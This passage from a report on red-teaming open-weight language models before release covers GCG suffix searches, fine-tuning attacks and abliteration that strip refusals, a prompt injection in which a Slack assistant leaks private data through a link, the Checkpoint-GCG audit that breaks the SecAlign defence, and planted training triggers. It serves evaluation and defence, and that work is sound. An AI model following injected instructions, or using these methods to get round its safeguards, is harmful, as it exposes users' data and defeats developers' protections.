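Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning works on nearly every open model, and *TAMPERBENCH* extends that finding to more model families and sizes. It can't extend their comparison with suffixes, because its nine attacks don't include GCG. They also omit removal of the refusal direction. *TAMPERBENCH* runs 40 trials per attack, so the time taken by one successful run understates the time needed to find it. If each trial took 25 seconds of training, 40 would take only about 17 minutes, plus the time to grade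 the replies.

### When the knowledge isn't there

Fine-tuning takes little data and compute when it only has to uncover what the model already knows. Researchers from the University of Oxford, EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tried to keep models from learning hazardous biology in the first place. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks* describes how they removed the 8–9% of the training data that covered it and trained models from scratch on the rest. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on over 300 million tokens, more than 4,000 times as much text as in the 16-step attack.

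The researchers ran these tests on their own method. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that defences are often claimed to resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but the best of them lasted only several hundred when outsiders attacked them. Filtering may be an exception because it removes knowledge instead of hiding it, but outsiders need to test that too.

Filtering training data can also remove only part of an ability. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody has independently verified these results. If they are right, the model kept most of the ability, and the refusals that Struppek and colleagues bypassed with a few words were still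 limiting access to it.

A suffix can't bring out knowledge that the weights don't contain, so none of this supports a suffix search. It does change how the developer should fine-tune. A 16-step run can show that refusals are easy to remove, but a developer who claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge has to train it for as long as a determined group might, with material the group could obtain.

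### What a weight holder could obtain

Fine-tuning better tests what someone with the weights could get from a model. It takes less compute than a suffix search, works on almost every request at once, and produces a model that the tester can run on full-length tasks. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for malicious tasks before deciding to release it. A suffix search on the same model would have tested its refusals, which people with the weights were going to remove anyway, and hundreds of abliterated versions have since appeared.

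If a fine-tuned copy of the model gives people no dangerous help beyond what they can already get elsewhere, a suffix that works on the original won't give people with the weights anything worse. If the copy does give such help, a failed suffix search doesn't justify publishing the weights, because the people the developer is worried about can make the same copy in an afternoon.

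## What does a suffix reveal that a fine-tuning attack does not?

A developer can fine-tune a copy of the model to find out what someone with the weights could get from it, but this reveals little about how the original will behave when an attacker can only supply text. Many attackers will be in that position even after an open-weight release, because hosting companies run published models for their customers and other firms build them into agents that read emails and web pages. Suffix searches are most useful for testing these products. They might also help a developer check whether suppressed knowledge is still in the weights, study how refusals fail inside the model, or look for secret triggers planted during training.

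### Instructions hidden in data

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model processes for someone else. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes a demonstration against the AI assistant in Slack, a messaging service for businesses. The attacker posted an instruction in a public channel. When a user asked the assistant about confidential information in a private channel, the assistant retrieved the attacker's message along with the private one, followed the attacker's instruction and put the confidential information into a link. Clicking the link sent the information to the attacker, who had no access to the private channel or the model's weights.

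Fine-tuning is a poor way to measure the risk of prompt injection. Almost any model can be fine-tuned to follow injected instructions, so well-defended and badly defended models would both fail the test. In experiments by Che and colleagues, the success of one prompt attack also predicted the success of another much better than tampering attacks did. To find out whether an email can hijack an agent, the tester has to leave the weights unchanged and put the attack in the email.

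### Training a model to ignore injections

SecAlign trains a model to treat some of its input as instructions and the rest as data. In one example from Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, the trusted instruction is to write a Python function, and the data describes the function's task, determining whether a number is prime. The training program adds a question about whether dinosaurs exist to the end of the data. The model should write the function and ignore the question.

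Each training example therefore has an input $x$ containing an injection, a good answer $y_w$ (the function) and a bad answer $y_l$ (that dinosaurs are extinct). The program takes the injected question and its answer from another example in the same public dataset, so nobody has to write attacks or label answers. It then lowers the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

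where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the model before this training, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training leaves the good answer's log probability unchanged and lowers the bad answer's by 20. With β at 0.1, as in SecAlign, the loss falls to 0.13.

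StruQ, an earlier defence, only raised the probability of the good answer. This does little to lower the probability of any other particular answer, because a language model can write so many different ones. SecAlign directly lowers the probability of the bad answer, the one that responds to the injection. On one model, it lowered that answer's average log probability to about −300, compared with −140 for StruQ.

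Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues trained models with their defence, SecAlign, using only simple, hand-designed kinds of injection. GCG takes over half an hour per example, too slow for training even with hundreds of GPU-hours available. They then tested the models on stronger attacks, including GCG. Each attack told the model to print one harmless word and succeeded if the reply began with that word. SecAlign reduced the success rate of the strongest attack from 89% to 1% on Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 97% to 8% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

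*May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about breaking such defences, likewise describes SecAlign as robust to almost all GCG injections, so a developer who relied on this standard test would have been satisfied with the defence.

### Searching through the training history

Developers often save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, use these checkpoints to attack the finished model. Their method, Checkpoint-GCG, works as follows:

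1. Run GCG on the model as it was before the defensive training, where a working suffix is easy to find.
2. Use that suffix as the starting string for a search on the next checkpoint.
3. When the search succeeds or gets stuck, carry its best suffix forward to the next checkpoint.
4. Continue until the last search, which runs on the finished model.

The weights change little between consecutive checkpoints, so a suffix that works on one usually needs only a few changes to work on the other. Ordinary GCG starts on the finished model with a meaningless string that may be very far from any solution.

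The table shows attack success rates on 50 prompts for three models trained with SecAlign. In the middle column, ordinary GCG ran for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG used on the same prompt.

| Model with SecAlign | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal steps | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | 32% | 32% | 84% |

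Extra steps made little difference to ordinary GCG, so it failed mainly because of where it started. Other improvements helped less. Starting from a suffix that had already worked on a different prompt raised the success rate on Llama 3 from 6% to 16%, and changing several tokens at once also gave 16%.

An attacker who plants text on a web page usually doesn't know what the user will ask, so a universal suffix is the more realistic test. Yang and colleagues searched for one suffix per model using ten prompts, then tried it on 198 new ones. The suffixes worked on 75% of the new prompts for Llama 3, 90% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen. Suffixes from ordinary GCG, run for the same number of steps, worked on at most 3.5%. On Llama 3, lengthening the suffix from 20 tokens to 30 cut the success rate on new prompts from 75% to 46%, probably because the longer suffixes fitted the ten training prompts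 too closely.

The audit takes little computing time by the standards of a model release. SecAlign's training on Llama 3 produced 898 checkpoints, but Yang and colleagues succeeded on all 20 prompts in one test using only the 64 checkpoints at which the weights were changing fastest. The search took about 2,000 steps per prompt at roughly three seconds each on A100s, or about 1.7 hours per prompt and 34 hours for all 20.

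### How long the developer's advantage lasts

Before release, only the developer has the checkpoints. If outsiders could never run this attack, a developer might reasonably dismiss a bad result as unrealistic. Yang and colleagues show that outsiders can do nearly as well if they have the weights from before and after the defensive training. They can make their own intermediate models by blending the two:

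$$\theta_a = (1-a)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + a\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

where $a$ goes from 0 to 1 in small steps. With 51 such blends in place of real checkpoints, the attack succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts against Llama 3 with SecAlign, and it took about 1,200 steps on average.

For many open-weight models, both sets of weights are public. Meta, for example, released both Meta-SecAlign and the ordinary Llama models it was built from. A developer can make blending harder by publishing only the defended version, but an attacker might be able to fine-tune the defence away and use the result in place of the missing weights.

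Some attackers won't need access to the defended model. A universal suffix that Yang and colleagues found on Llama 3 with SecAlign worked on 64% of prompts to the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign, which uses a newer Llama and an improved version of the defence. Suffixes found on Mistral and Qwen didn't work on it at all.

*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) reports that even ordinary GCG succeeds 21% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version of its model and 47% against the 70-billion version, and that the model remains vulnerable to other strong attacks.

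### Does the test have to be a suffix search?

A developer could test for prompt injection without gradients. Nasr and colleagues broke Meta-SecAlign with attacks that search directly over text, the kind they generally recommend. So developers concerned about attackers who control only the prompt have reason to attack the unmodified model through its input, but not necessarily with GCG.

Still, Yang and colleagues published their first results before those attacks appeared. They used GCG, the same search algorithm that had seemed to show SecAlign was safe, and added only a better starting point. A developer can do that with files it already has, but can't count on inventing next year's best attack. The method also works with other searches. The success rate of BEAST, which uses no gradients, rose from 0% to 80% on Llama 3 with SecAlign when it worked through the checkpoints.

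The suffixes can also help repair the model, which a fine-tuning attack can't do because it produces no hostile text to train on. Yang and colleagues trained the defended Llama 3 further on 30 prompts with Checkpoint-GCG suffixes, then attacked it again on 20 others. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 50%. Training on ordinary GCG suffixes reduced it only to 85%. These numbers are rough because the test used only 20 prompts, and a model that fails half the time is still not safe to give access to someone's email.

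Getting a model to print one word is also much easier than getting an agent to carry out a harmful action. An agent's builder can limit which tools it may use, require a person to approve payments, or filter out text that looks like gibberish. These measures are worth having whatever the audit finds, but the model's developer can't assume that every builder will use them.

### Is the suppressed knowledge still there?

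Fine-tuning may teach a model the knowledge that the tester is checking for. If a developer has tried to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a model, and a tester then fine-tunes it on biology papers, any correct answers it gives to biology questions could come from knowledge it retained or from the papers. A suffix leaves the weights unchanged, so any knowledge it brings out must have been in the model already, unless the suffix itself supplied the answer.

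Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested this on Zephyr-7B. They compared two unlearning methods, RMU and NPO, with ordinary refusal training on the same subject. To measure each model's knowledge, they used 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. They took the most probable of the four letters as the model's answer, so that a refusal couldn't mask its knowledge.

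Earlier papers had reported that GCG didn't work against RMU. Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU, which disrupts a model's activations once the model detects a hazardous subject. They put the adversarial tokens before the question, where the tokens could prevent that detection. They optimised one prefix for each model on six questions that the original model had answered correctly and the altered model had not.

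The table gives accuracy on the full set of questions. The original model scored 64.4%, and guessing would give about 25%.

| Attack | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Optimised prefix | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Fine-tuning on 10 examples from outside the suppressed subject | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| Removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

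The prefix recovered most of RMU's lost accuracy. In experiments by Che and colleagues, which used a different base model, the best prompt attack on RMU had recovered only eight percentage points. A standard prompt attack can evidently miss a lot of knowledge that an adapted one finds.

### Can a suffix force the right answer?

An optimised suffix can make a model output information that it didn't learn in training. In the original GCG experiments, 20 tokens were often enough to make a model print an exact string chosen in advance. If a tester searches for a suffix that makes the model name a particular chess opening, and the search succeeds, the tester may have learned nothing about the model's knowledge of chess, because the answer was already in the target string.

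The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, because the search only has to make one of four letters more probable. A separate suffix for each question could produce a perfect score on a subject that was not in the model's training data.

Łucki and colleagues largely avoid this by using the same prefix for every question. Their search used the answers to six questions, each a choice among four letters, which contain only 12 bits of information in total. That isn't enough to specify the correct letters for the other 1,267 questions. A prefix that favoured one letter would score about 25% if the correct letters were evenly spread. The six training questions, if included in the results, can account for less than half a percentage point.

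To be more certain, a tester can run the same search on a model that never learned the subject, such as one trained on data with that subject filtered out. If that model's accuracy also rises, the search is doing something other than recovering knowledge.

The bigger problem for suffixes is that fine-tuning can also recover knowledge without teaching it to the model. Ten examples from outside the suppressed subject can't contain the answers to more than a thousand questions about it, yet training on them recovered more knowledge than the prefix did from all three models and hardly changed their general ability. Che and colleagues got similar results with non-hazardous biology papers. Removing directions from the activations, which leaves the stored weights unchanged as a suffix does, also restored RMU's full accuracy.

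*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that suppressed abilities can resurface when someone attacks or modifies a model. In most cases, a short fine-tuning run on unrelated text is the easier way to check for suppressed abilities. A universal prefix is most useful when only long training on relevant material raises the score, because the tester then can't tell whether the training restored old knowledge or added new knowledge. If a prefix optimized on a few questions works on many others, the knowledge was already there. If no prefix works, the tester still can't tell, because the search may have failed.

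### How refusal fails inside the model

Suffixes also let researchers study how a refusal fails while the model's weights stay the same. Researchers can run the same request with a suffix that works and one that fails, then compare what happens inside the model.

Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 GCG suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small model from Google, optimising each for a single request. They then tried every suffix on 741 harmful requests, nearly 900,000 combinations in all. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

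Researchers investigated how the suffix affects the reply. In a language model, each token collects information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The last tokens before the reply are markers that the chat software adds to show where the model's answer begins. When the researchers stopped these markers from collecting information from the suffix, almost every attack that had succeeded now failed. Blocking other routes from the suffix made much less difference.

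A second experiment replaced the attention output at the marker tokens in failed attacks with the output from a successful attack on the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded. The suffix therefore seems to have most of its effect through a few tokens just before the model's answer.

To measure how strongly a suffix controls those tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculate what share of the information arriving there comes from it. If $y_i$ is the contribution of token $i$ to the last marker token, and $Y$ is the sum of all the contributions, then the share that comes from a group of tokens $T$ is

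$$D_T = \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\right) \cdot Y}{\lVert Y \rVert^2}$$

The shares of all the tokens add up to 1. With invented numbers, the question in the chess example might have a share of 0.5 when the suffix is meaningless, but only 0.05 when a strong adversarial suffix has 0.85. The model would then begin its answer with very little information about what it was supposed to refuse.

In the real measurements, the share for GCG suffixes was about one and a half times that for other added text, including hand-written jailbreaks. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to have larger shares. The correlation was 0.55 at the layer where it was strongest, so the share explains only part of the difference between strong and weak suffixes.

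The researchers also combined suffixes with prefilling, in which the tester writes the opening of the model's answer. Prefilling worked better with GCG suffixes than with a meaningless suffix. A suffix that only made the opening more probable would have added nothing, since the opening was already written, so the suffix must also weaken whatever makes a model return to refusing after it has agreed. A tester who tries prefilling alone may therefore underestimate what the two can do together, though fine-tuning will often do better than either.

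### Are suffixes a good way to study refusals?

The best-known finding about refusals came from a simpler method. As Cakar and colleagues describe, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found the refusal direction by averaging a model's activations over harmful requests, doing the same for harmless ones, and subtracting:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Removing this direction stopped refusals, and adding it caused them, even for a request to list the benefits of yoga. These two tests are good evidence that the direction helps cause refusals, and neither needs an adversarial suffix.

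Cakar and colleagues then used suffixes to investigate where in the model the direction matters. They found that suppressing it everywhere worked better than suppressing it at one place, and concluded that the model's safety training is spread throughout its calculations. But their suffixes mostly removed stock refusal phrases, so the experiment may have located the source of those phrases and missed other parts of the refusal.

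In *CRaFT*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that prompt attacks are a poor tool for this kind of research. A suffix changes the prompt, so when the model complies, it may have stopped refusing or it may have interpreted the prompt as a different request. They instead study unmodified requests for which refusal and compliance both have substantial probability. They trace which internal features push the model toward refusing or complying, then reverse the most influential one.

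On Gemma-3-1B, reversing that single feature produced unsafe replies to 57.4% of harmful requests on average, compared with 12.1% for GCG and 6.7% for no attack. A method that gets more harmful replies doesn't necessarily explain refusals better, but this one identifies a specific part of the model that researchers can examine further, while GCG produces a nonsensical string whose effect they still have to explain.

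Suffixes are probably not the best tool for studying refusals in general. They are still necessary for learning how suffix attacks work, which a developer might want to know in order to block them.

### Have these findings led to better safeguards?

Ben-Tov and colleagues built a safeguard from their results. While the model is running, it finds the 1% of connections from the user's text to the marker tokens that have the strongest attention, and cuts each to a tenth of its strength. This needs no training. They tried it on 1,500 existing prompts with GCG suffixes:

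| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% |

Scores on two tests of general usefulness fell by at most about two points. This result is promising, but the suffixes were made for models without the safeguard. JBShield, which also relies on a model's activations, looked just as good until Derya and Sunar included it in the search objective. Somebody should test this safeguard the same way before a developer relies on it.

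The same findings have also made attacks stronger. When Ben-Tov and colleagues changed GCG to reward drawing attention to the suffix, a suffix worked on average on 21% of requests to Gemma2, up from 11%, and on 9% of requests to Llama 3.1, up from 2%, with the same compute. Hobbyists used the refusal direction to develop abliteration, a way of removing a model's refusals.

Anyone with the model's weights can leave out the attention safeguard, just as they can leave out a filter. A hosting company could still use the safeguard to protect its service from customers who use adversarial suffixes.

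### Triggers planted in training

Someone who can tamper with a model's training data might teach it to behave normally until it sees a secret string, called a trigger, and then to stop refusing requests. A fine-tuning attack wouldn't reveal the trigger, because the fine-tuned copy would answer every request whether or not the original model had one. A suffix search looks for strings that make the unmodified model comply, so it could find the trigger.

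A trigger trained into a model may be extremely hard to find. Suppose the trigger is five tokens long and the model responds only when all five are present. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 strings of that length. Getting one or two tokens right would have no effect on the loss, so the gradient would not guide the search. GCG has a much better chance if the model responds a little to part of the trigger. Whether it does probably depends on how the trigger was trained.

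The tester also has to guess what the trigger does. An ordinary target string will work if the trigger turns off refusals. But if it makes the model insert a flaw into code or recommend a certain company, the tester would have to think of that behavior before choosing a target string.

A universal suffix is not necessarily a deliberate trigger. The strongest of the 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2 worked on up to 60% of requests, and there is no reason to think anyone planted them. Nearly every model seems to have strings like these, so a tester would need another way to tell a deliberate trigger from an accidental weakness.

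A developer worried about triggers can measure how well the search finds them. The developer could take a copy of the model that refuses chess questions, train it to answer them whenever the prompt contains *lamp river seven*, and see whether a tester who doesn't know those words can recover them with the search. Repeating this with triggers of different lengths would give a success rate. Without that rate, a failed search is very weak evidence that a model has no trigger.

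### Which use has the best evidence?

The evidence is strongest for using suffix search to test the unmodified model against people who can only supply text. Fine-tuning can't measure that risk because it changes the model. Suffix search using SecAlign's checkpoints exposed a serious weakness that other attacks later confirmed.

The studies of how suffixes work come second. They include direct experiments on the model's internal connections, which are better evidence than correlations, but most of the work was on one small model and its practical value is still uncertain. The test for suppressed knowledge comes third because, although it works, short fine-tuning runs recovered more knowledge with less effort. The search for planted triggers comes last because it is supported here only by an argument, with no measured success rate.

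## Who has run this test before a release, and what should a report contain?

Microsoft reported using GCG before it released its open-weight model phi-4, but it ran the search on an older model. OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab focused mainly on fine-tuning, because they wanted to know what someone with the weights could get out of their models.

### Phi-4: suffixes from an older model

Microsoft's AI Red Team, an independent group that looks for safety and security flaws in the company's AI products, spent two weeks testing phi-4 in late 2024. The team acted as both average users and attackers, and tried jailbreaks, encoded prompts and attacks spread over several turns. Phi-4 resisted these techniques well, but the team found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with further safety training.

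The team also ran GCG on phi-3-medium, a model from the previous generation, and found that the resulting suffixes did not transfer to phi-4. Microsoft mentions no search on phi-4 itself. It doesn't give the number of suffixes, the length of the searches or the requests used, and it doesn't make clear whether this test came before or after the extra safety training. The most important omission is how often the suffixes worked on phi-3-medium, because weak suffixes seldom transfer.

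A transfer test like this does show whether old attacks work on the new model, and sometimes they do. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) took a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 from social media and tried it on the model's successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The new model refused every harmful request when asked directly, but the unchanged jailbreak worked 100% of the time. The jailbreak was a readable prompt, not a GCG suffix, but DeepSeek could have caught it before release with the kind of test Microsoft ran.

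The phi-4 result provides almost no evidence about new suffixes. In the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, suffixes from older models succeeded about a twentieth as often against versions of Qwen2.5 as a direct search did. If a transfer test has a one-in-twenty chance of exposing a model that has a working suffix, a developer who was 90% sure that such a suffix existed should still be 89.5% sure after the test finds nothing.

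Testing transfer makes sense when the new model will stay closed, since outside attackers then have to search on a different model. With phi-4, they can search on the model itself. It has 14 billion weights, so by the earlier arithmetic a default run for one request takes about 1.6 hours on an A100 and costs around $3. Microsoft could easily have afforded a direct search, and it acknowledged that phi-4 needed more red teaming across a broader range of scenarios.

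### gpt-oss: training the model to be dangerous

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company argues that tests of an open-weight model should include a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify it.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI trained a model to estimate its worst-case risks in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed a technically skilled attacker with a large compute budget. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which removed its refusals, and also tried to make it more capable. For biology, the model practised web browsing and learned from data from human experts. For cybersecurity, it practised on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into deliberately vulnerable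 systems.

The resulting models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" risk level. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what people could do in biology. Wallace and colleagues write that these results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

OpenAI also tried to train gpt-oss in new skills, as a well-funded attacker might. This goes much further than the short fine-tuning attacks described earlier, which mostly uncover skills a model already has.

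OpenAI inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests, and gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe replies about 98% to 99% of the time. The jailbreak section of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* mentions no suffix search. In another test, a user tried to make the model write "access granted" when its standing instructions said not to do so unless a secret condition was met. Gpt-oss-120b passed 78% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 64%, compared with 92% for the closed model o4-mini.

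That second test would suit a suffix search very well because it has a forbidden phrase, like the Purple Problem, and the attacker is a customer who can only supply text.

### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked a small group of outside experts to review its fine-tuning method and adopted 11 of their 22 recommendations. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, made 17 of the 22, and OpenAI adopted nine of those.

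Two of METR's requests would also apply to a suffix search. METR asked OpenAI to report refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and to separate failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability. OpenAI responded with results for a version trained only to stop refusing. METR also asked for clear criteria for when a model reaches the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close the model came.

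The review had limits. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review and approve its account. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change. METR disclosed all this, and any outside group that runs a suffix search for a developer should do the same.

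### Inkling and other releases

Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported malicious fine-tuning tests before release. Thinking Machines Lab provided another example in July 2026, when it described a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst that Inkling could do. It also ran its own safety tests, and the four outside organisations with early access each took a different area:

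- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users.
- FAR.AI tested dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Because this conclusion is only about added risk, it can be true even of a model that is easy to misuse.

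Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), which covers a smaller version, both mention "refusal-suppressed variants" of the models but no suffix search. According to both cards, the models occasionally comply with role-play and indirectly worded prompts about harmful topics. The cards advise businesses to add filters rather than rely on the refusals alone. The advice is useful, but a business can't tell from it whether a determined customer would get past the refusals 2% of the time or 90%.

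A search on Inkling would have been practical for its developer. The model has 975 billion weights, but only 41 billion are active for each token, so a default run for one request needs just under five A100-hours of compute. Memory is the larger obstacle, because Inkling needs at least 2 terabytes just to run at 16-bit precision and more to compute gradients. But a company that has trained a model this size already has the hardware.

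Some developers have published much less. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a paper introducing software for testing models with and without their safeguards, found only a brief safety evaluation in Alibaba's report on Qwen2.5. It found no reported safety evaluations for DeepSeek's models, and therefore no reported suffix search. That was in July 2025, before the DeepSeek release policy described earlier.

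More recently, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists several outside tests done before the release of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. The security firm Gray Swan tested Beam's resistance to adversarial attacks and prompt injection, and another firm, Irregular, tested its cyber abilities. Reflection AI also reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. The compliance rate on harmless requests is useful because a model that refused everything would have a perfect record against suffixes.

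### Scores that look alike

Many developers report results on StrongREJECT, which supplied the automatic grader mentioned earlier. The table compares these scores with results on the adversarial part of FORTRESS, another safety benchmark. Higher scores are better. The figures come from Thinking Machines Lab's card for Inkling.

| Model | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS, adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 98.6% | 78.0% |
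| Kimi K2.6 | 99.8% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.6% | 36.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.7% | 96.0% |

Inkling and DeepSeek V4 Pro are tied on StrongREJECT but 42 percentage points apart on FORTRESS. Struppek and colleagues used three fairly simple attacks on the DeepSeek model, and each succeeded at least 98% of the time in every domain they tested. A StrongREJECT score near 99% is therefore very weak evidence of how a model will respond to an attacker.

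Readers can't tell from "tested with GCG" alone whether testers ran a new search on the model or used suffixes found on another one. HarmBench includes a GCG program that testers can run on their own model, and JailbreakBench, another public benchmark, also covers GCG. Ubicloud, a cloud company, used JailbreakBench's GCG and PAIR tests on several models after their release. Kimi K2.6 scored 100 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 93.5. The comparison also included Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model. Ubicloud couldn't have computed that model's gradients, so any GCG suffixes it used there must have come from another model.

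For now, developers largely decide for themselves what to test and how much to publish, and official guidance does little to settle what they should do. The EU code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, which leaves room for argument about whether evaluators need gradients. Casper and colleagues write that there is still no standard procedure for testing models under tampering.

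### What a report should contain

Microsoft described its GCG test in one sentence. Readers need much more detail to understand what such a test shows. Most of the items below follow from failures described in earlier sections.

| What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The exact version tested, its chat template and its standing instructions | The result may not apply to the published model, or to a copy with a different template |
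| The model on which the search ran | Readers may mistake a transfer test for a direct search |
| The search method, suffix length, target strings and settings | Readers can't tell a weak search from a strong one |
| The FLOP budget and the number of restarts | One search may look comparable to the best of 50 |
| The requests used in the search, and separate ones for testing | A suffix may work only on the requests it was made for |
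| The judge, with its error rate on replies that people have checked | The same replies may count as 70% success or 35% |
| Results without a suffix, and refusals of harmless requests | A model that always complies or always refuses may be misread |
| Results on a control model that is known to be breakable | A faulty program looks the same as a robust model |
| Loss curves and success rates at several budgets | Readers can't see whether a longer search would have succeeded |
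| Results of fine-tuning the same model | Readers may think that resistance to suffixes protects against people with the weights |

The developer should also decide in advance which results would delay the release, and publish that threshold. Otherwise, it may be tempted to set the limit at 15% after seeing a 12% success rate. METR had a similar problem when it couldn't see OpenAI's thresholds.

A report on the model that refuses to discuss chess might look like this, with invented results. The model has 8 billion weights. The developer runs GCG on the final version with its normal chat template, using 25 chess questions, 2,000 steps, 512 candidates per step and three different starting strings. The developer keeps the suffix that does best on those 25 questions, then tries it on 100 new ones. A chess player reads all the replies.

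| Test | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| New questions without a suffix | 1 |
| New questions with the best suffix | 4 |
| Control: copy trained never to write "bishop", same search | 91 |
| New questions after a short fine-tuning run | 95 |

The three searches take at most 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 270 A100-hours, which would cost around $550. The control shows that the search can break a model trained to avoid something. The release candidate resisted much better, although four successes in 100 are compatible with a true success rate of 1% to 10% for this suffix. The last row shows that readers shouldn't expect the refusals to stop anyone who has the weights.

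The developer chose the suffix before looking at the 100 new questions. This matters because if the developer had tried many suffixes on those questions and reported the best one, some of the success would have been luck. The developer would then also need to report how many suffixes it tried.

### What to do with a working suffix

If the search had succeeded on 60 questions instead of four, the developer could have retrained the model, postponed the release, warned the companies that planned to host it, or released the model anyway and reported what the search found.

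| Choice | Copies run by hosting companies | Copies that people download |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain before release, then search again | Protected as far as the retraining works | The same, until someone changes the weights |
| Postpone the release | None exist yet | None exist yet |
| Warn hosting companies | Protected if they add effective filters | Not protected |
| Publish a corrected version later | Protected once the company switches | Protected only if the owner installs it |
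| Release with the result stated | Depends on what the company does | Depends on what the owner does |

Only retraining puts protection into the weights of every copy from the start. But the developer has to run a new search on the retrained model, because training against known suffixes often leaves a model open to new ones, as the Purple Problem showed. Trying the old suffixes again would only test whether they transfer from the earlier version, as the phi-4 test did with suffixes from a less closely related model.

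Postponing the release gives the developer time to do this. The developer can also open the model in stages. Thinking Machines Lab suggests monitored access through a programming interface, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders. Casper and colleagues recommend widening access gradually, so that developers can watch for unexpected uses and change their safeguards. However, a few months without incidents on a hosted service shouldn't reassure anyone about suffix attacks, because the users couldn't compute the model's gradients.

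Hosting companies can block known suffixes. That stops people who copy the string, but anyone with the public weights can search for another. A warning is more useful if the company also adds a filter for unusual text in general, or retrains its own copy. OpenAI points out that businesses can fine-tune gpt-oss to resist jailbreaks they encounter, and they could train on a set of working suffixes. But many businesses will have downloaded the model without telling anyone, so the developer can't warn them.

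It is better to state the result when releasing the model than to leave it out. A shop that reads "one suffix worked on 60 of 100 new requests" knows that it needs its own safeguards, which it might not learn from a general warning about jailbreaks. Attackers also learn from the result, but mainly that a search is worth trying.

### Should anyone publish the strings?

Zou and colleagues notified OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing their attack in 2023, so the companies had time to block the suffixes on their hosted services. Advance notice helps less with an open-weight model that is already public, because nobody can correct all the copies.

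FAR.AI, where Struppek and colleagues work, tells developers about flaws they can patch. It shares unpatched and unpatchable flaws with the wider community so that businesses and policymakers can take them into account. Sharing them doesn't require publishing a working attack, because a business mainly needs to know how often the refusals fail and under what conditions.

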